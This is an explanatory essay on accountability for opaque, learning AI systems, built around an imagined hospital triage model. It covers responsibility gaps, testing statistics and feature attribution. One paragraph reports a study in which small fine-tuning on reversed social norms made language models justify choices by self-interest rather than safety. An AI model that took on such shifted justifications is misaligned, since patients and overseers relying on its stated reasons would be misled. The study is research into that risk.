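# Accountability for opaque, learning AI systems, and the limits of stakeholder input and ethical guidelines

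## Accountability, opacity, learning, stakeholders and guidelines defined

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who must answer for what an AI system does. AI policies commonly require someone to be accountable for each system and organisations to consult the people with a stake in it, and they advise developers to follow ethical guidelines. Accountability is familiar from government and business, where a minister answers to parliament and an employee to a manager. It is harder to achieve when nobody can fully explain why a system produced a given result, and when the system's behaviour changes from one month to the next.

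In an imagined case, a hospital's emergency department buys a triage model, a program that estimates how urgently each arriving patient needs a doctor. The model uses the patient's age, symptoms, pulse and blood pressure to assign a priority, which a nurse can accept or overrule. The company that sells the model is its provider, and the hospital is its deployer. Every week the provider retrains the model on recent patient records and sends the hospital a new version. One day the model gives a man with chest pain a low priority, the nurse accepts it, and he has a heart attack in the waiting room.

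### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Bovens (2007) traces its roots to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they owned. Citizens now expect the authorities to account to them instead. The word has gathered so many meanings that Bovens likens it to a "dustbin filled with good intentions".

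His remedy is a narrow definition, which many writers on AI have since taken over. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question. The forum is the person or body to whom the actor answers, such as a court, a regulator, a manager or an audit office. Bovens divides the relationship into seven elements:

1. there is a relationship between an actor and a forum
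2. the actor has an obligation
3. to explain and justify
4. its own conduct
5. the forum can ask questions
6. the forum can pass judgement
7. the actor may face consequences.

A press release from the triage model's provider about the model's accuracy would fail most of these tests, because the company publishes it voluntarily, addresses it to nobody in particular and does not have to take questions.

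Scholars dispute the last element, the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens insists on the possibility of sanctions, since without it the actor is only handing over information. He prefers the looser phrase "may face consequences", which covers bad publicity, because many ombudsmen obtain redress without the power to punish and because a forum can also reward.

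Lindberg (2013), who counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of "accountability", objects to the vocabulary of actor and forum. He thinks it reinvents an older idea and blurs the line between accountability and other limits on power. Kun (2025) reports in *Can AI be Accountable?* that Lindberg also allows sanctions only for failing to answer or answering inadequately. On that view, a provider that admitted to careless testing would have met its obligation, and punishing the carelessness would fall to some other institution. Bovens's version fits ordinary usage better, because few people would call a company accountable if it could admit to carelessness and face no penalty.

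### Five blanks to fill

A rule that "someone must be accountable" leaves most of this relationship open. Mashaw (2005), in *Structuring a "Dense Complexity"*, makes the point about American government. The familiar charge that bureaucrats are unaccountable is always false as it stands, he argues, because officials always answer to someone for something. The critic wants a different arrangement and should say which. Mashaw asks six questions of any arrangement. They cover the person who answers, the person or body that can demand the answer, the conduct at issue, the process, the standards and the effects of a breach. The process largely follows from the forum, since a court has one procedure and a hospital board another. That leaves five blanks:

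- who answers
- to whom
- for what
- by what standard
- with what consequence.

Kun's historical example includes all five. Under clause 61 of Magna Carta, in 1215, the king of England and his officials answered to twenty-five barons for offences against any man, and any four of the barons could bring a complaint. The charter set the standard, and the consequence for breaching it was armed force. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) gives a modern case, in which a bank answers to a customer for the algorithm that rated the customer's credit. The customer complains that the data were discriminatory, and the bank may have to revise the decision.

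European policy texts have seldom defined accountability this precisely. Novelli and colleagues found that the European Commission's expert group on AI used the term for both an overarching principle that applies to all its other requirements and a set of practices such as audit and redress. The EU's AI Act, then still a draft, did not define it.

People who fill the blanks differently are discussing different kinds of accountability. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, takes an example from research on the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect, so its defenders and critics can both be right. Similarly, the provider of the triage model may answer to the hospital for their whole contract but owe no account to the man in the waiting room. Lechterman concludes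 that accountability needs two things: agreement on who owes an account to whom, for what and by what standards, and an actor who is able to give that account. Opacity and learning threaten the actor's ability to give it.

### Transparency, moral responsibility and liability

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies relevant to accountability for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They found that writers often treat accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability.

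Transparency means making information available. Bovens regards it as a prerequisite for accountability, because a forum needs information, but publishing information does not by itself lead any particular forum to scrutinize it. Chaturvedi and colleagues call transparency without accountability "publication without consequence". Explainability, the capacity to show why a model gave a certain output, has the same limit. A chart of the factors behind the man's low priority describes the decision, but somebody still has to judge it.

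Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves praise or blame. Merel Noorman's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the usual conditions, including a causal connection between the person and the outcome, and knowledge of the possible consequences. A person can judge their own moral responsibility in private, but accountability requires an outsider who asks for an account. Novelli and colleagues hold that someone who is accountable only to themselves is not accountable at all.

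Philosophers disagree about how accountability and responsibility connect. Lechterman describes one view, that people can be accountable only for things they are also responsible for. Helen Nissenbaum, an early writer on accountability in computing, held instead that people can be accountable for harm caused by their subordinate, pet or machine even when they are not responsible for it. Bovens's definition is consistent with Nissenbaum's view in practice, since a hospital director can owe a regulator an explanation of the heart attack without having done anything wrong. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

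Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm. It can exist without blame, as under strict liability, where the injured party does not have to prove fault. The provider's insurer could compensate the man even if nobody explained his low priority. Conversely, a regulator can question the hospital about its triage model before any patient is harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an earlier version of its entry, warned that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that asking only who must pay hides much of what matters about responsibility.

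### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when people who need to know why it behaved as it did cannot find out. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, credit scoring and fraud detection.

The first kind of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The provider of the triage model might treat its code and training data as trade secrets. A court order or a better purchasing contract could end this secrecy.

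The second source of opacity is lack of expertise. Even if the man's family and the hospital's lawyers had the code, they could not read it themselves, though they could hire someone who can.

The last source is the nature of machine learning and the scale at which people use it. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the outputs fit the examples in the data. In a large model, a great many parameters combine to produce the man's low priority, and an engineer may find none that corresponds to "chest pain" or to any rule a doctor would recognise. Fully disclosing the system to experts does not solve this problem.

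The difference matters because accountability normally requires an actor who knows what happened to explain it to a forum that does not. The actor can still do this when the opacity comes from secrecy or a lack of expertise, but not when it comes from the model itself, because then the actor does not know what happened either.

### Learning before release and change after it

"Learning" can refer to the training that sets a model's parameters before release, which every machine-learning model undergoes, or to changes in those parameters after release. If the provider freezes the parameters before release, the model's behaviour may still be hard to explain, but testers can examine the same model that will be used with patients.

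Other systems go on changing after release, and they can do so in several ways:

- Retraining on new data gives the model new parameters, as happens every week in the hospital.
- A supplier can update the parts around the model, such as its safety filters or its standing instructions, and leave the parameters alone.
- An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, may store notes on earlier cases and consult them later. Its behaviour then shifts with experience even though nobody has issued an update.

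Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that deployers, too, change the documents a language model searches and the instructions it receives, so the system a regulator inspects may differ from the one running a week later. Even a frozen model can begin to fail when its surroundings change, for instance when a nearby clinic closes and a different mix of patients arrives.

A small amount of additional training can change how a language model justifies its choices. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on modules for three language models of 9 to 12 billion parameters, leaving the original parameters unchanged. They used about 2,900 examples of social norms about fairness and cheating, training one set of modules on the norms as people had stated them and another on reversed versions. They then tested the models on unseen examples and on 100 constructed dilemmas,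 such as whether an assistant that discovers a user's secret should reveal it to the user's partner. The models trained on the reversed norms shifted from justifying their choices by safety to justifying them by self-interest. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer can write in plain language, could suppress this pattern or bring it out.

The dilemmas were invented and posed outside a clinic, and the researchers acknowledge a dispute over whether a model's stated reasons reflect what produced its output. The experiment still shows that a modest update or an edited paragraph of instructions can change both what a system does and how it explains itself.

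### Stakeholders and ethical guidelines

A stakeholder is a person or organisation that has an interest in a system or is affected by it, whether or not they use it. The triage model's stakeholders include the nurses who read the priorities and patients who have never heard of the model. Stakeholder input is any process that gathers such people's views, from a usability test to a share in decisions.

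Bovens distinguishes consultation, which gathers input before a decision, from accountability, which requires an account afterwards. Consultation also lacks justification, judgement and consequences. A patient panel that comments on the design of the triage model is therefore not yet a forum. It would become one if it could call the hospital back after the heart attack, demand an explanation and trigger some consequence. Bovens leaves open how many existing panels meet that test, since panels often lack the power to judge or sanction.

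An ethical guideline is a non-binding text that tells developers or companies which values or practices to follow. Companies, governments and professional bodies have published many for AI. Unlike these guidelines, the codes of established professions such as medicine bind every member and are enforced by disciplinary tribunals. A guideline can specify the standard without specifying the actor, the task, the forum or the consequence. A voluntary commitment is a specific public promise by a company that no law obliges it to make. It goes a little further than a guideline because it specifies an actor and a task, though it need not specify a forum or a consequence.

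### The triage model and the five blanks

| Blank | Possible entries for the triage model | How easy to fill |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Provider, hospital, nurse, individual engineers | Easy for organisations, hard for individuals |
| To whom | Court, health regulator, hospital board | Easy |
| For what | The low priority, the nurse's acceptance of it, the weekly update | Hard |
| By what standard | Average accuracy, missed emergencies, comparison with nurses | Hard |
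| With what consequence | Compensation, suspension of the model, disciplinary action | Easy once the forum is known |

Existing institutions serve as the forums, each with its own sanctions. If anything, there are too many forums, and they require different information and apply different criteria. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. For example, a court hearing the man's claim might ask about fault, while the hospital board asks about waiting times.

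Finding the actor is harder because so many people contributed. Engineers selected the training data, a manager approved that week's version, the hospital chose the product and the nurse accepted its output. This is the problem of many hands, and Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the organisation to account as a single body, start with the person at the top and let superiors deal with their subordinates, hold every member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens finds the individual approach the most morally adequate, but it requires knowing who did what. The forum doesn't need to know this if it treats the organisation as the actor, although in the triage case it must still choose between two organisations.

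What they should answer for depends on what they can explain. The nurse can explain why the low priority seemed plausible, and the provider can explain how it chose the data, what tests it ran and why it retrains weekly. If the model itself is opaque, neither can explain why this man received a low priority, so they have to account for the human decisions around the model instead. Investigating those decisions still requires the version of the model that was used. If the provider overwrote Tuesday's model on Friday and kept no copy, investigators will be testing a different one.

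Bovens considers legal accountability the most unambiguous kind because courts apply detailed legal standards, but the standard for a triage model is less settled. The hospital could require the model to match experienced nurses on average, to miss fewer than a set share of heart attacks, or to do no worse than the previous version. These standards can conflict, since an update that improves the average may still do worse for patients with this man's symptoms. Lechterman argues that people cannot use a theory of accountability to choose among such standards. Once they have chosen one, the theory can help them check whether it was followed. The hospital chose its standard when it signed the contract, before the first weekly update arrived.

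## Philosophical arguments about who answers for a machine that learns

The hospital in the triage example agreed to weekly updates to a model before anyone had built them. When one version gave the man with chest pain a low priority, the engineers, the managers and the nurse could each truthfully say they had not known it would. Philosophers disagree about whether this ignorance excuses them, and about how much it matters if it does.

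### Four barriers from 1996

Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in 1996, when programmers still wrote most software rule by rule. She worried that computers were causing more and more harms that nobody answered for. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, re-examines the barriers for systems that learn from data.

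One barrier to accountability is the problem of many hands. In ordinary software, separate teams write separate modules, no one makes all the decisions, and a fault may lie in the code, the hardware or the connection between them. Machine learning involves a longer chain of people. One group defines the task and picks the data, another chooses the type of model, others train many candidates and keep the one with the best score, and another monitors it in use. Developers also often start from a model that many people at a different company built. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing a harm through this chain as a solvable technical problem. They also warn that stakeholder input can be used to shift blame. If the provider had designed the triage model with patients, it could later shift some of the blame onto the patients.

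Nissenbaum's next barrier is the habit of excusing errors as "bugs", as if they were a natural hazard of software. This excuse is more persuasive now than in 1996, when it could look like a ploy, because a statistical classifier will get some cases wrong however carefully people build it. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that its developers expect to be 94 per cent accurate. The developers can say they expected some errors if it reaches that figure, and call the shortfall a bug if it doesn't.

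People also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Systems that learn give people something new to blame, because training usually involves some randomness. Changing only the order of the training examples can produce tumour detectors that perform quite differently, so a developer can blame a missed tumour on chance.

The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Companies assert strong property rights in their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does, typically in the licence. Cooper and colleagues find the practice thriving, for example when providers cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors. Learning does little to worsen this barrier, which depends on contracts and law, and a company could disclaim liability for a spreadsheet on the same terms. But learning worsens the other three barriers because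 it obscures who contributed what and gives people better grounds for saying they could not have known.

### The argument from control

Matthias turned this excuse into a general argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the way people normally assign responsibility for machines. An operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and by using the machine as described, she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

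A machine that learns while in use does not fit this rule. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the terrain it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle drives into a hole, although the operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered after landing.

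Matthias traces the loss of control through successive kinds of programming:

- A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect the whole program and fix any error.
- An expert system draws conclusions from a store of written rules. Its programmer may not know the order in which it searches them, but she can still read and correct them.
- A neural network contains no such rules to read, so its developers can find out how it behaves only by giving it test cases.
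- In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, often while in use. Its parameters keep changing, so earlier tests go out of date, and it has to make mistakes because trying poor actions is how it finds better ones.
- An autonomous agent acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may not hear of a fault until much later.

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it.
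2. A person has enough control over a machine only if they can predict what it will do.
3. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do.
4. Therefore, it is not fair to hold its makers or operators responsible for what it does.

If no other person is a candidate, nobody is responsible, and this is the responsibility gap. Matthias thinks society cannot avoid this gap by giving up learning machines, because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for fixed programs. He concludes that moral practice and the law will have to change.

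### Testing the premises

Premise 1, that responsibility requires control, is plausible for blame. Matthias also applies it to legal liability, where it is much weaker. An insurer can owe compensation for an accident it had no power to prevent, and a duty to explain does not depend on control either. So even if the argument succeeds, it establishes a gap in blame but does not remove the duties to explain and to pay.

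Another question is what a person must have controlled to be responsible. Nobody at the hospital controlled the man's priority, but somebody decided to buy a model that would change every week. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people can be culpable for such a choice. Their examples are a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system that kills civilians, and a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They consider the point more controversial for developers, who have less say in such decisions.

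Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He grants that a manufacturer of learning lifts might be responsible for selling them without advertising their dangers, but says there may have been no safer kind to sell. That defence suits a Mars vehicle better than a triage model, because the hospital already had nurses sorting patients and can explain why it preferred the model.

Premise 2 makes control depend on prediction, so the argument rests largely on how precise the prediction has to be. A lift company might know that 97 per cent of its lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge because it does not rule out an error in any particular case. Cooper and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a margin of error results from human decisions, and that developers who treat it as a fixed property of the system are using it as a scapegoat.

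One of Matthias's own examples supports them. He describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. When it wrongly tells a healthy person that they have cancer, Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible, because he did the best he could. The programmer could not have known which patients would get a false alarm, but he knew that some would, and he preferred false alarms to missed cancers. That may be a good enough reason not to blame him. It is also what the patient would want explained, and the programmer can explain it.

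Premise 3 is true of some learning systems and doubtful for others. The Mars vehicle changes with every stretch of ground it crosses, and an AI agent that keeps notes on earlier cases also changes as it works. The triage model changes only when it is updated. The provider can test each new version on old patient records before releasing it, hold back a version that does badly, and keep copies of every version. The provider still may not know why a version behaves as it does, but it has chosen how often the model changes and how much testing comes first.

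The last step of the argument concludes that no one is responsible because each candidate fails to qualify. Kiener (2025) rejects this step and argues that AI produces "responsibility abundance", in which many people are responsible for the same harm. On this view, the engineers, the manager who approved the version, the hospital and the nurse could all bear some responsibility for the heart attack. That would fill the gap but leave the problem of many hands, since each could still point to the others and a court or regulator would have to decide how much each owes.

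### Four gaps in the triage case

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias identified only one of at least four responsibility gaps, which have different causes.

The culpability gap arises when someone suffers harm and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. In the triage case, perhaps the engineers could not foresee the effect of that week's records, the manager saw normal test results, and the nurse had no reason to doubt the priority. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm. They also worry that victims become less likely to receive compensation and have no proper target for their anger, which may lead them to look for a scapegoat.

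Moral accountability, in their sense, is the everyday expectation that people can explain their actions to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. The nurse is in the same position if the man's wife asks why he had to wait. She can say that the model ranked him low and that this seemed plausible to her, but not why the model ranked him low. This gap in accountability can exist even when nobody did anything wrong and nobody wants to blame her.

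The public accountability gap concerns officials who owe the public an explanation. When government agencies adopt automated systems, discretion moves from the officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, many of them in private companies. If the hospital is public, some of the power to decide which patients can safely wait passes from its senior nurses to the provider's data team. The public has no established way to question that team, and the provider may refuse to disclose how its system works.

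Active responsibility concerns the duties people have before anything goes wrong. Some people do not recognise these duties. A technology manager might sincerely believe that reducing her product's harmful effects is not her job, and a triage engineer might regard average accuracy as his whole task. Others recognise their duties but lack the training or resolve to act on them. For example, a nurse might know she should overrule doubtful priorities but feel unable to contradict the model on a busy night.

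Learning is only one cause of these gaps. Large bureaucracies produced harms without culprits long before machine learning, and a government can lose oversight of even a simple, fixed program by outsourcing it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that making AI explainable would be enough. If experts explain the man's low priority six months later, that does not show anyone could have foreseen it. An explanation is not always necessary either, since a person who knowingly releases an inexplicable system can answer for releasing it.

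They propose designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control", which requires two things. First, the arrangement must respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people, such as a nurse's judgement that a patient looks worse than his pulse suggests. Second, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can and cannot do, and recognise that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. The hospital could meet the second condition by putting a senior doctor in charge of the model, provided she learned its weaknesses and had the power to suspend it.

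A person's name on a form would not be enough under this proposal. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines the related question of whether people can become responsible for harm caused by AI just by declaring that they take responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also accept that some systems may be incompatible with meaningful human control, including learning systems that reprogram themselves in ways that do not demonstrably follow their designers' or users' reasons.

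### Denying the gap

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts other philosophers' responses by whether they doubt that the gap exists, accept it without much concern, or consider it a serious problem. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, is one of the doubters. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), summarises their reasoning as a dilemma. If someone can trace the harm to a responsible human, there is no gap. If nobody can, and people cannot sensibly blame a machine, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit, so there is still no gap. When lightning strikes a family's house, for example, they have suffered a misfortune, but it would be odd to say that a culprit is missing.

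The dilemma is a good argument against the idea that every harm must have a culprit. It is less convincing when people built and profited from the thing that caused the harm, because the man's family can reasonably ask whether those people should have built it differently. The other three gaps remain even if the family is wrong to look for someone to blame. For example, the nurse still cannot explain the priority, and the provider's data team still answers to no public body. Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that it may be appropriate to hold some machines responsible in certain ways. The provider could correct the model after the heart attack, but the family would still need a person to tell them what had happened and to pay for it.

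Part of this dispute is about what the word "gap" should mean. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025), connect the disagreement to a much older one about reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment and gratitude that people direct at those who harm or help them. Philosophers who think responsibility consists largely in being a fitting target for such feelings tend to see a problem when no one is a fitting target, while those who give the feelings less weight have less reason to worry.

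### Whether a gap would matter

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps may exist and asks when they occur and why they matter. He defines a gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does, because of the system's autonomy. He then describes an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. She could not predict its behaviour with any precision, but she is plainly to blame because she should have taken more care. She would be even more clearly to blame if she had known that the risk was high or had wanted the vehicle to hurt someone.

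Königs concludes from this case that autonomy never excuses carelessness or malice, so anyone who believes in responsibility gaps has to find them among people who took proper care. They must also describe conduct that would be blameworthy with a conventional machine but blameless with an autonomous one. He thinks no one has done this yet. Matthias's lung-cancer program is not such a case, because its designers took reasonable care, and most people would also excuse the makers of a conventional device who had taken as much care.

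If gaps arise only after people have taken due care, a careless provider still faces blame, punishment and claims for damages. This also answers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's worry that people who can escape blame will stop preventing harm. Königs adds that a duty to pay need not depend on blame, so a blameless provider might still owe the man compensation.

Königs also considers an objection from the ethics of war. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that killing people with autonomous weapons treats them like vermin unless someone can be responsible for their deaths. A similar argument might apply to a patient whom a machine sent to the back of the queue. Königs replies that there are many other ways to show respect, the most powerful being to do everything possible to avoid harming people. If a triage model saves more patients than nurses do, he would presumably consider it more respectful to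 use the model. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects to the idea of being indifferent to a responsibility gap, arguing that a gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This objection is largely about words, and Königs could restate his view by saying that the cases in question are not gaps.

A more serious difficulty is that the triage model has no single engineer in charge of it. Königs gives his engineer sole charge of the vehicle to set aside the problem of many hands. Each contributor to the triage model may take reasonable care with one part while the combination is dangerous, and Königs says only that some of his findings will probably carry over to such cases.

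The other difficulty is the standard of care. The philosophers Simpson and Müller earlier compared AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse although nobody is culpable. They argued that such failures are acceptable if society keeps the risk to each person as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge involves, whereas people are still arguing about the standard for AI. They also object to letting technical experts set the threshold, and point out that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on the profession's opinion. Without an agreed standard, nobody can say whether the provider that retrains its model every week was careless, and Königs's constraint cannot be applied to it.

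### Gaps worth having

Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. He bases this on tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and a person must sacrifice one. For example, a doctor may have the time and equipment to save only one of two dying patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Whichever she saves, she has failed the other and may feel guilty for years.

Some people cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was a right answer. Some make the choice and bear the guilt, and often unfair blame as well. Others pass the choice to another person, who then suffers instead. Danaher argues that a machine, at least with present technology, can make the choice without suffering. This relieves the doctor only if nobody traces the responsibility back to her, so society has to accept the gap in responsibility to get the benefit.

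One objection is that delegating is also a choice, and Ezio Di Nucci holds that people who delegate a decision to a machine remain responsible for the result. Danaher discusses a hospital management team that lets a machine divide its budget between treatments. He agrees that the managers can be responsible for the decision to delegate, but denies that they are responsible for the outcome in the same way. Similarly, parties who send a dispute to an arbitrator can be fully justified in doing so without being responsible for the ruling. If the choice was truly tragic, he thinks it would often have been unfair to blame the managers even if they had made it themselves.

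Danaher restricts his argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to consider reliable. Medical triage is his leading example, but the argument does not cover the man with chest pain. The model ranked him wrongly, and nobody had to sacrifice him to save another patient. A correct ranking would have been better by everyone's standards. The argument would apply if two patients needed the last bed equally badly. A hospital that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a motive to describe ordinary errors as tragic choices, and outsiders could not easily tell the difference if the model was opaque.

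### Paying without blame

Strict liability avoids most of these disputes because it does not depend on fault. Cooper and colleagues recommend it for harms to which many people contribute. Without it, they argue, the victim bears the cost of bad luck. Placing the cost on whoever is best able to prevent the harm gives that party a reason to take extraordinary care. In the triage case, that party would probably be the provider.

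Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that compensation is valuable but warn against treating it as a complete answer. A liability rule generally takes effect only after provable harm, so it does not apply to a provider that takes foolish risks but causes none. A rich company may also prefer paying damages to changing its product. And the man's wife could receive a cheque without learning why he had to wait.

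The replies bear on the four gaps as follows.

| Reply | Culpability | Moral accountability | Public accountability | Active responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the machine was a choice | Closes the gap if someone knew, or should have known, the risk | Someone can explain the release, though not the output | Helps if a public forum can question that person | Gives people a reason to take care before release |
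| There is no gap | Denies it | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| A gap would be harmless | Accepts it where everyone took due care | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Depends on an agreed standard of care |
| Some gaps are welcome | Accepts it for tragic choices | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Accepts it for tragic choices |
| Strict liability | Leaves it open, but compensates the victim | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Helps if the damages are high enough |

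### What argument leaves open

Philosophers can settle some of these questions by argument alone. Königs's example of the engineer is enough to refute the claim that unpredictability excuses everyone, and no survey is needed to show that a duty to pay differs from a reason for blame. Philosophers can also find missing premises this way, such as the one Matthias needs to infer from a failure to predict an error that nobody is responsible for it.

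Other disagreements are about facts. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect the culpability gap to make people less careful, while Königs sees no reason why it should, and only evidence about how developers and managers behave could show who is right. Whether observers blame the nurse, the hospital or the model is also an empirical question. Argument cannot set the standard of care either, because that requires deciding how many missed heart attacks a hospital should tolerate in return for shorter queues.

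Even with an agreed standard, the provider would have to find out whether each new version met it. How much the provider could learn from tests, or from an explanation of the model's outputs, is partly a mathematical question.

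## Mathematical limits on what testing and explanation can show

A contract for the triage model might require the provider to "ensure that the system behaves properly", but nobody could check compliance with that clause as written. An inspector would first need to know which outputs count as failures, how many failures the hospital will tolerate, among which patients, and whether the limit applies only to this week's version or to every version. She could then run the model on test cases or ask for an explanation of its outputs, but mathematical results limit what she can learn from either.

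### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose the hospital counts it as a failure when the model gives a low priority to a patient who needed a doctor at once. The provider picks 3,000 past patients at random, runs the current version on their records and finds no failures. That does not mean the failure rate is zero. If a version fails with probability p, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

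(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.1 per cent and n = 3,000, this comes to about 5 per cent. A version with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent or more would therefore rarely pass every test, and the provider can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit when no test fails is 3 divided by the number of tests. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

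Even a failure rate of 0.1 per cent may be too high. In a department that sees 200 patients a day, it would mean one failure every five days. The figure is also an average over all patients. If one patient in fifty arrives with chest pain, the sample contains only about 60 of them, and finding no failures among 60 patients shows only that the failure rate for chest pain is below about 5 per cent. To show a rate below 0.1 per cent for that group, the provider would need 3,000 patients with chest pain.

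The result also applies only to the version tested, and only while patients and working conditions stay the same. Because the provider retrains the model every week, it would need 3,000 tests for each of 52 versions, or 156,000 a year, to have the same assurance about each one. Each of those 52 conclusions has a 5 per cent risk of error. To be 95 per cent confident about all 52 at once, the provider would need about 6,900 clean tests per version, or roughly 360,000 a year.

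The main cost of testing is having doctors decide what the right priority would have been, since running a model on stored records is cheap. The provider could save money by using the same 3,000 records every week, but the calculation holds only if those records never influence the model. If engineers adjust each version until it passes, or the records end up in the training data, a clean result is very weak evidence of how the model will perform on other records.

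The provider might object that one week's retraining changes the model only slightly, so last week's tests should still be some evidence of how it behaves. That depends on how much two versions with the same test scores can differ.

### Models that tie in tests and differ in use

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this by training the same models repeatedly and changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the model's starting parameters. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. The procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily.

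In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier 50 times. On ordinary test images, the models averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary images gave little indication of its score on the pixelated ones.

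The same thing happened with a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. The versions performed similarly on the camera types in the training data but varied more on a new type. Two of them gave risk estimates that were almost equally well calibrated for the familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed for the new one. The test set for the new camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, but a statistical comparison suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation.

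Researchers trained 100 versions of a language model that scores how similar two sentences are. The versions had similar accuracy but varied in how far they relied on gender stereotypes. The correlation between how strongly a version associated women with particular occupations and the proportion of women in those jobs in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. For example, some skin-cancer classifiers learned to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Any accurate model trained on such images would tend to have that defect, so an inspector who found it in one version could expect it in the next. When a defect depends on the random seed, finding none in Tuesday's version is little evidence that the version replacing it has none. The provider's objection therefore fails unless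 the provider can measure how much its versions differ.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing separately for each behaviour that a particular use requires. The hospital could require every version to pass tests with readings from a new blood-pressure monitor, a winter surge of flu patients, and patients whose heart attacks cause unusual symptoms. Such a list is a better contract term than "behaves properly" because a provider can comply with it and an inspector can check it, but somebody has to think of each item in advance.

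These experiments used models from 2020, so the figures do not show how much today's systems vary. But a test cannot distinguish between models that get the same score on it, whatever their size.

### Feature attributions as evidence

Since no list of tests covers every patient, the inspector may also ask why the model gave the man a low priority. A common way to answer is feature attribution, a family of methods that score each input's contribution to the output. A chart for the man might show +10 for his age, −15 for his blood pressure and zero for his pulse. The inspector might conclude from the zero that a slightly faster pulse would have made no difference.

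Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this conclusion does not follow. Their theorem covers methods that have two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the model's output for this patient minus its average output over a baseline, which is a set of comparison cases such as the training data. In symbols, Φ₁ + … + Φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
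- **Linearity.** If the model simply adds together separate functions of each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

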